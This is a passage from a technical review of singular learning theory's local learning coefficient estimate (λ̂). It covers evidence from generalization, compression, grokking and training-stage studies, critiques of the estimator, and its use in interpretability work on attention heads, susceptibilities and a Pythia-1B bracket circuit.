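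No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have ranked λ̂ against rival predictors in this way. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, test sixteen pairs of measures but leave out λ̂. They find that sharpness measured with larger perturbations often explains generalization much better than curvature at the solution. This is mildly encouraging for λ̂, which also averages the rise in loss over finite perturbations.

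*Flatness After All?* (2025) predicts the gap between test and training performance from a soft rank of the Fisher matrix, which counts the directions with substantial curvature. The Kendall correlation between the rank and the gap was 0.84, so the rank put about 92% of pairs of networks in the right order. For a quadratic loss, a soft rank of this kind is twice the ideal λ̂. The result therefore suggests that λ̂ would also predict the gap well, but it gives no reason to prefer λ̂ to a measure based on curvature alone.

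### Compression

If λ̂ measures how precisely a network's weights must be set, it should also predict how far the network can be compressed. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) develop this idea in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* using a two-part code. A sender first transmits a probability distribution chosen from the model, then the data encoded with that distribution. Specifying the distribution more precisely shortens the second message but lengthens the first. With n examples, the best tolerance is about 1/n. If the weights that give nearly the same distribution fill a fraction V of weight space, the code for that distribution has length −log V, which becomes λ log n − (m−1) log log n by the volume law. In the realizable case, Urdshals and colleagues prove that some two-part code is longer than a code based on the true distribution by only this amount plus a bounded term.

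The step from this theorem to practical compression is heuristic. Rounding d weights to a grid of spacing h divides weight space into cells of volume h^d. If a cell can have the same volume as the low-loss region, each weight needs about (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε) bits. But a cell of that volume can extend outside the region. For the loss (u+v)², the low-loss region is a strip with width of order √ε, so the grid spacing must also be of order √ε. Each weight then needs about ½ · log₂(1/ε) bits, twice what the formula gives.

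In their main experiment, Urdshals and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters and at many points in training. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss had risen by 0.5. Models with a higher λ̂ needed more levels, and the relationship was nearly linear over much of training (R² = 0.98), though the fit leaves out some checkpoints. Both quantities also increase during training, so they would be somewhat correlated even if they were otherwise largely unrelated. The experiment is still a useful check at a scale where no theoretical values exist. Urdshals and colleagues name the sensitivity to sampler settings and the likely gap between λ̂ and λ as their main limitations.

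In the Pythia models, λ̂ rises during training while predictions improve, so a low λ̂ does not by itself indicate a better model. This is consistent with the free energy formula, in which a large enough drop in loss outweighs a higher λ. Comparing λ̂ is informative about generalization mainly between networks that fit their training data about equally well.

### Grokking

Grokking allows this comparison within a single training run. A network that groks fits its training examples early, predicts new ones badly for a long time, and then improves abruptly. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks with squared activations to add numbers modulo a prime p. In one experiment, they used p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units and averaged the results over 100 runs. They computed λ̂ from the training data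 alone, but its curve closely resembled that of the loss on held-out examples. λ̂ rose to a peak and then fell as held-out accuracy climbed, while training accuracy hardly changed.

The trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature in all directions, followed almost the same course as λ̂ until the end of the transition, so λ̂ added little information beyond curvature during that period. Afterward, λ̂ kept falling until it reached a plateau, while the trace began to rise.

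A lower λ̂ is not a reliable sign of better generalization across architectures. When the width varied, the final λ̂ rose in proportion to the number of hidden units, although networks of every width eventually generalized. A wide network could implement the same solution as a narrow one with its spare units switched off, which would keep λ low, but the trained networks evidently did not do this. Lakkapragada also mentions, without giving figures, that on a task with sine waves, a wide ReLU network meant to memorize had a lower λ̂ than a linear model built from sine and cosine functions, which was meant to generalize.

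Cullen and colleagues also derive formulas for λ, but these do not explain why λ̂ falls during grokking. For a typical generalizing solution with K hidden units, λ is K(3p−1)/2. This is half the number of weights after subtracting one per unit for a rescaling symmetry, so it reflects almost no degeneracy specific to the solution. For a memorizing solution whose first layer stays frozen at random values, λ is at most pK/2, about a third of the generalizing value. By these formulas, λ would rise as the network moves from memorizing to generalizing. It could fall instead if the trained network effectively used fewer than about a third of its units, and Cullen and colleagues allow for solutions that use only some of them. Training the first layer could also raise the memorizing value.

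### Is λ̂ measuring a singularity?

λ describes a limit of unlimited data, while every λ̂ comes from a finite amount. In the post *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Dmitry Vaintrob argues that the two can be so far apart that singularities do not explain the measured value. The example is a network with one input, 128 tanh hidden units and one output, which makes 256 weights. The function to learn is zero.

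Vaintrob expands the network's output in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal for Gaussian inputs. The loss is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. For tanh networks, the coefficients shrink roughly as exp(−c√k), where k is the polynomial's degree and c is a constant. With n examples, a learner cannot detect a component whose squared coefficient is far below 1/n, so only about (log n)² components matter. Vaintrob infers that λ̂ should grow roughly as (log n)² until it reaches its limit, and a sampling experiment supported this. The post gives the limit as 64 and concludes that reaching it would take an astronomical amount of data.

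The figure of 64 was wrong. Gerraty, a doctoral student working on singular learning theory, pointed out in the comments that the true λ is much smaller, and Vaintrob agreed. The exact formula appears in Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*. With H hidden units, and s standing for √H rounded down,

λ = (H + s² + s) / (4s + 2)

This is 5/6 for H = 3, the same as Kurumadani's upper bound, and about 5.65 for H = 128. Watanabe assumes uniform rather than Gaussian inputs, but λ should be the same because in both cases the network computes zero only if the sums of aᵢbᵢ, aᵢbᵢ³ and so on are all zero.

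The value 64 is correct if the incoming weights are frozen and only the 128 outgoing weights learn. Training both layers lets the network reach a far more degenerate region, where the incoming weights are also close to zero. Watanabe shows that this effect can be large in a bigger network, with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units. For a Bayesian learner of the zero function, the expected excess error is about 500,000/n with the first layer frozen, but at most about 13,737/n with both layers trained, despite twice as many trainable weights.

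Vaintrob replied that the correction does not solve the basic problem. Under the post's growth law, the data needed to reach the limit still increase faster than any power of the width. But at 128 units the correction greatly reduces the data needed. If λ̂ grows as (log n)², lowering the limit from 64 to 5.65 divides the required log n by about 3.4, which would reduce a requirement of 10²⁰ examples, for instance, to about a million.

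Gerraty also pointed out that the argument depends on λ growing with width, and that λ doesn't grow in two-layer linear networks or in some ReLU networks. For example, a linear network with one input and one output that learns the zero function has a loss proportional to (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …)², and its λ is 1/2 at any width. Vaintrob accepted the exception for linear networks.

In an earlier post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob raises a separate problem, that exact degeneracy is fragile. For the loss w⁴ + 0.001·w², the second term dominates very close to zero, so λ is 1/2. But while nβ is well below a million, most samples lie where the first term dominates, and λ̂ is close to 1/4. Real data seldom make such small terms vanish exactly. Vaintrob's example is weight matrices whose singular values (how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions)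 decline gradually instead of dropping to zero.

λ̂ is still useful. Vaintrob accepts that the volume of the low-loss region governs Bayesian generalization, that this region tends to be larger for models that generalize well, and that λ̂ measures its size at a given tolerance. When λ̂ is below λ, as in the zero-function example, the function is easier to learn from limited data than the limiting theory predicts. Vaintrob also does not propose returning to curvature, since the Hessian in this example is zero at the origin.

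The dispute is over whether λ̂ reflects an exact singularity. Vaintrob thinks it can, but only in models with perhaps 20 parameters and in linear or shallow quadratic networks on highly symmetric tasks. The deep linear networks that validated the estimator and the quadratic networks in the grokking study are close to these cases, so the agreement between λ̂ and theory in those networks is weak evidence that λ̂ approximates λ in a ResNet or a language model.

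## What degeneracy shows about a network's internal structure

λ̂ could be useful for studying networks even if it never reflects an exact singularity. Developmental interpretability is the study of how structure forms inside a network during training. Its central claim is that when a network acquires a new computation, the geometry of the loss around its weights changes too. Researchers could then detect the new computation from λ̂ without knowing in advance what to look for. Much of this work comes from Timaeus, a research organization that collaborates with Murfet. In a survey, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list it among six orientations in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal mechanisms.

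### Stages of training

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tested the claim on two small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One has about 3 million parameters and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. It consists mainly of two layers of attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The other has about 50,000 parameters and does linear regression. It takes a series of pairs (x, y) that follow a hidden linear rule with some noise, and predicts y for a new x.

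Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ̂ throughout training, smoothed the curve, and divided training into stages at the plateaus, where the curve's slope against the logarithm of training time was close to zero. The idea comes from Bayesian learning, where the posterior can move suddenly from one region to another, as in the toy model of superposition. If training does something similar, λ̂ should level off briefly while the network stays near one solution. They found five stages in each run, then looked for matching changes in behaviour and structure.

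| Model | Training steps | Changes during the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predictions approach the best possible from the current token alone |
| Language | 900–6,500 | The model learns common sequences of three and four tokens and begins to use word position |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads develop; λ̂ falls |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads develop, and the model begins to learn from its context |
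| Language | after 17,000 | None found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | The model learns the best prediction that ignores the example pairs |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | The model learns to use the example pairs |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Predictions get worse for unusually large inputs, and many normalization weights go to zero; λ̂ falls |
| Regression | after 320,000 | None found |

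Previous-token heads and induction heads work together to continue repeated sequences. Suppose "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text and "Ada" appears again later. A previous-token head records at the position of "Lovelace" that "Ada" came before it. At the second "Ada", an induction head attends to this position and raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next.

The stages match the structural changes only approximately. The scores for previous-token heads rose through both the third and fourth stages, and the heads of the induction circuit had begun to interact in the second. The researchers chose what to measure partly from earlier studies of the same architecture, not from λ̂ alone. Runs with other random seeds had similar stages. Hoogland and colleagues leave open whether changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure, and the version published in 2025 dropped the word "Drives"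 from the title.

The falls in λ̂ are hard to explain with existing theory. In the usual Bayesian transition, the posterior moves to a region with lower loss and higher λ. The free energy formula also allows λ to fall at constant loss, but no full account of these stages exists. For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues suggest a partial explanation, which is that once many weights in the final normalization layer are zero, many other weights no longer affect the output.

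### One component and one kind of data

A single LLC for the whole network cannot show which part of it changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) therefore refines the LLC in two ways. The weight-refined LLC fixes every weight outside one component and measures how the volume of low-loss settings shrinks within that component. The data-refined LLC replaces the loss on the training distribution with the loss on another kind of data, such as computer code. SGLD estimates these refined LLCs by moving only the chosen weights and computing the loss on the chosen data.

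Wang and colleagues tracked refined λ̂ for each of the sixteen attention heads in the 3-million-parameter language model during training. They also classified the heads by behaviour as previous-token, current-token, induction or "multigram" heads. Removing multigram heads mostly harmed the prediction of common token sequences. A clustering algorithm given only the refined λ̂ curves grouped the heads by type. In the second layer, heads with higher values had memorized more sequences, while those with lower values followed simple rules such as induction or matching brackets.

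The refined estimates for two induction heads were nearly identical on ordinary text at the end of training, but one head had a clearly higher estimate on code. This suggested that it had specialized in the kinds of repetition common in code. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing each head in turn and examining the predictions that worsened most. For the head with the higher estimate on code, these more often involved punctuation and special characters.

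In another experiment, Wang and colleagues measured the loss on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple sequences. On this text, the estimates for the first-layer multigram heads fell late in training, although the heads still mattered for predicting sequences. The researchers inferred that these heads had stopped predicting some simple sequences to support heads in the second layer. Interventions supported this inference. A second-layer head that matches brackets came to depend on the first-layer heads at about the expected time, but only for nested brackets.

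Nobody knows the true refined coefficients, and Wang and colleagues expect the estimates only to be in the right order. Even the true values need not add up to the value for the whole network. If the loss is (u+v)² and u and v belong to different components, each component has a coefficient of 1/2, but the pair's coefficient is also 1/2 rather than 1. Redundancy can also make refined coefficients miss a computation completely. Ji and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs a + b − ab, where a and b are both 1 and the correct output is 1. Changing either weight alone has no effect, so both refined coefficients are zero. Changing a by u and b by v gives an error of uv, so the joint loss is u²v² and the joint coefficient λ is 1/2.

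### Susceptibilities

Susceptibilities measure how a component responds to a small change in the data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, start from a quantity φ, the rise in loss when only the component's weights move. The average of φ under the posterior is closely related to the refined LLC. Now suppose that a small fraction h of the data comes from a new distribution, so that the population loss changes from L to L + hΔL. The posterior, which is proportional to exp(−nβL) times the prior, changes as well. Differentiating the average of φ with respect to h and dividing by nβ gives the susceptibility:

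χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

The covariance is over weights from the original posterior, so researchers can calculate the response to a change in the data without retraining the network. To study a single token in its context, they set ΔL to the loss on that token minus the average loss. They then subtract each head's average susceptibility. A negative result means changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to raise the loss on this token, so the head helps predict it. A positive result means the head makes the token harder to predict.

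Baker and colleagues arranged these values in a table, with a row for each token and a column for each head, and used principal component analysis to find its main patterns. This separated the induction heads from the multigram heads in the 3-million-parameter model. The first component explained 95% of the variance in one layer and 99% in the other. Later components, including the one that identifies the induction circuit, each explained less than 2%.

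In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, a small language model. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and found 510 clusters. One cluster contained variable names that followed a multiplication sign, whatever the letter. Asterisks used for multiplication fell into different clusters from those used for formatting. In most of the 30 randomly chosen clusters they checked, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens.

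The researchers compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that express a model's internal activity as combinations of a few features at a time. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched a feature. The features came from the larger Pythia-70M because none were available for Pythia-14M. Gordon and colleagues caution against reading too much into the match rate, since each token belongs to one cluster but usually activates several features. Many clusters also contain only one token, such as a comma, so some matches may reflect little more than the token's identity. The clusters stayed coherent when the researchers recomputed susceptibilities in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Clustering the larger models directly produced fewer clusters, between 241 and 358.

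### Choosing data to change structure

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use susceptibilities in reverse, to find a change in the data that produces a desired change in the measured structure. If χ is the matrix of susceptibilities, a small change dh in the data changes the measured structure by dμ = χ·dh. They use the pseudoinverse of χ to solve for the smallest dh that gives the desired dμ.

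Wang and Murfet reweighted the training tokens of the 3-million-parameter language model along the data pattern associated with the induction circuit. Reweighting in one direction made the circuit form earlier, and reweighting in the other delayed or prevented it. They also trained transformers to classify bracket sequences, using data that two rules fitted perfectly. One rule checks whether the brackets nest correctly, and the other checks only whether there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Since the losses are equal, the posterior favours the rule with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet calculated how each training example affected the λ of each solution, then changed the data to raise the λ of the unwanted one. When they retrained the networks, a larger proportion learned the intended rule.

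These experiments come closer to a causal test than the evidence from training stages does, because the researchers changed the data and then saw the structure change. The researchers assume that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours, and the experiments' success is some evidence for this. But giving more weight to repeated sequences might speed up induction whatever role degeneracy plays. In September 2026, Wang, Donoway and Murfet applied the approach in *Patterning in Practice* to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training, to try to reduce its biases.

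### Degeneracy as an obstacle

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) treats degeneracy as a problem for interpretation. If a layer's activity never varies in some direction, weights that act only on variation in that direction can take any value without changing the network's output. An analyst who reads the weights directly will therefore see connections that do nothing mixed with those that contribute to the computation. The same problem arises when changes in a direction have no effect on later layers, or when several ReLUs switch on for exactly the same inputs.

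Bushnaq and colleagues proposed rewriting the network in coordinates that leave out the unused directions, hoping the remaining parts would interact sparsely. In a companion paper, they found that this method, the *Local Interaction Basis*, gave sparser interactions than principal component analysis in small networks, but no substantial improvement in language models. They also gave a heuristic argument that networks made of separate modules are more degenerate. If that is right, the amount of degeneracy is evidence of how modular a network is, even though the unused weights themselves are uninformative.

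### A test against a known circuit in Pythia-1B

In November 2026, Ji and colleagues compared geometry with a circuit in Pythia-1B that they had identified independently. The circuit predicts closing brackets in nested sequences such as ( [ ] ). Using interventions alone, they assigned roles in this task to 26 of the model's 144 components, which are its 128 attention heads and 16 multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). When they removed the information about open brackets from the components that write it, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random information of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

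They then measured the geometry of all 144 components at 154 points in training. They defined the loss as the difference between the original model's predictions and the perturbed model's. The trained weights are an exact minimum of this loss, and its Hessian there is the Fisher matrix. For comparison, they measured each component's causal effect by setting its output to zero and recording how much the predictions changed.

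Changes in the Fisher trace, the total curvature over a component's weights, correlated with changes in the component's causal effect. The median correlation was 0.51 after controlling for loss, weight size and training step. But the correlation was still 0.50 when Ji and colleagues replaced each component's own causal effect with the median over all components, so most of the agreement came from a trend across the whole model. Another measure correlated at 0.97 and was specific to each component, but it measures the effect of slightly rescaling the component's output, which is a small version of the intervention used to measure causal effect.

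The measure closest to λ is the soft count of directions that affect the loss. Its changes correlated at 0.40 with a component's own causal effect and at only 0.13 with the median effect, so it contained information about individual components. But the correlation was 0.47 outside the circuit and only 0.09 within it. As a circuit component develops, its effect can grow along directions that already affect the loss, which leaves the count unchanged. For example, if a model outputs sθ plus noise and the correct θ is 1, λ is 1/2 for every positive s, but the effect of setting θ to zero grows as s².

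At the end of training, an estimate of the LLC ranked the components much as the interventions did, with a correlation of 0.64. For brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16. That sample had just 177 closing brackets, and the circuit had not been identified on such text. The correlations also depended on how Ji and colleagues scaled the perturbations, and rose to 0.86 and 0.56 with another scale. The estimate therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, unlike the theoretical λ.

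### Sampling beyond the trained solution

For the final comparison, Ji and colleagues used a sampler that accepts or rejects each proposed step, because SGLD moved too far. Under standard settings, SGLD chains ended about three to seven times the typical size of a weight from where they began, and none stayed in the region where the model's predictions barely changed. With a smaller step size, the loss often fell below its starting value because the gradient steps trained the model on the sampling data, and most estimates were negative. A pull strong enough to keep the chains in the region made the loss gradient negligible, so the samples reflected only the pull.

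Their main SGLD run used weaker settings but did even more damage. At the end of training, it raised the full model's loss on closing brackets from 1.38 to 10.56, close to the 10.83 of uniform guessing among all tokens. If sampling always raises the loss to about the same level, λ̂ rises whenever the original loss falls, because λ̂ is proportional to the difference between the two. The full model's λ̂ did closely track minus its loss throughout training, with a correlation of about 0.99.

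This cannot explain all the training stages that Hoogland and colleagues found. In their regression model, λ̂ fell while performance on typical inputs continued to improve. Their models were also far smaller than Pythia-1B, so the displacements in Pythia-1B do not show how far SGLD moved in their models.

### What λ̂ adds to the Hessian

Within the region where predictions barely changed, the Fisher matrix accounted for almost all of the estimate. For the smallest perturbations, a purely quadratic loss gave the correct average to within hundredths of a percent. The fourth-order correction to the soft count was typically about 0.03%. Higher-order degeneracy, which λ reflects but the Hessian does not, therefore had almost no effect on the estimate here.

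The soft count can still be more useful than a single Hessian statistic. It depends on how curvature is distributed over all directions, while the trace gives only the total, and it was more specific to individual components. This could help explain why Hoogland and colleagues found clear stage boundaries in the regression model with λ̂ but not with the Hessian statistics they tried, even if λ̂ contains nothing that the full Hessian lacks. In Pythia-1B, no one value of the count stood out as λ, because the count grew about fourfold with each tenfold increase in inverse temperature over much of the range Ji and colleagues tested.

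When SGLD left the region, its estimates reflected more than curvature. They followed the fourth-order part of the loss, but this part mostly reflected a trend shared by all components. The estimates also rose with the model's internal record of the distance to the last unmatched bracket. The correlation was 0.46, higher than for any of the local measures. It was only 0.02 between neighbouring checkpoints, so λ̂ did not show when that record formed.

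These results come from one model and one artificial task. λ̂ may still detect higher-order degeneracy in smaller networks, but anyone who claims that it does should provide evidence. Researchers could test this by computing the full Fisher spectrum throughout the training runs that Hoogland and colleagues studied and checking whether the soft count from curvature alone has the same plateaus.
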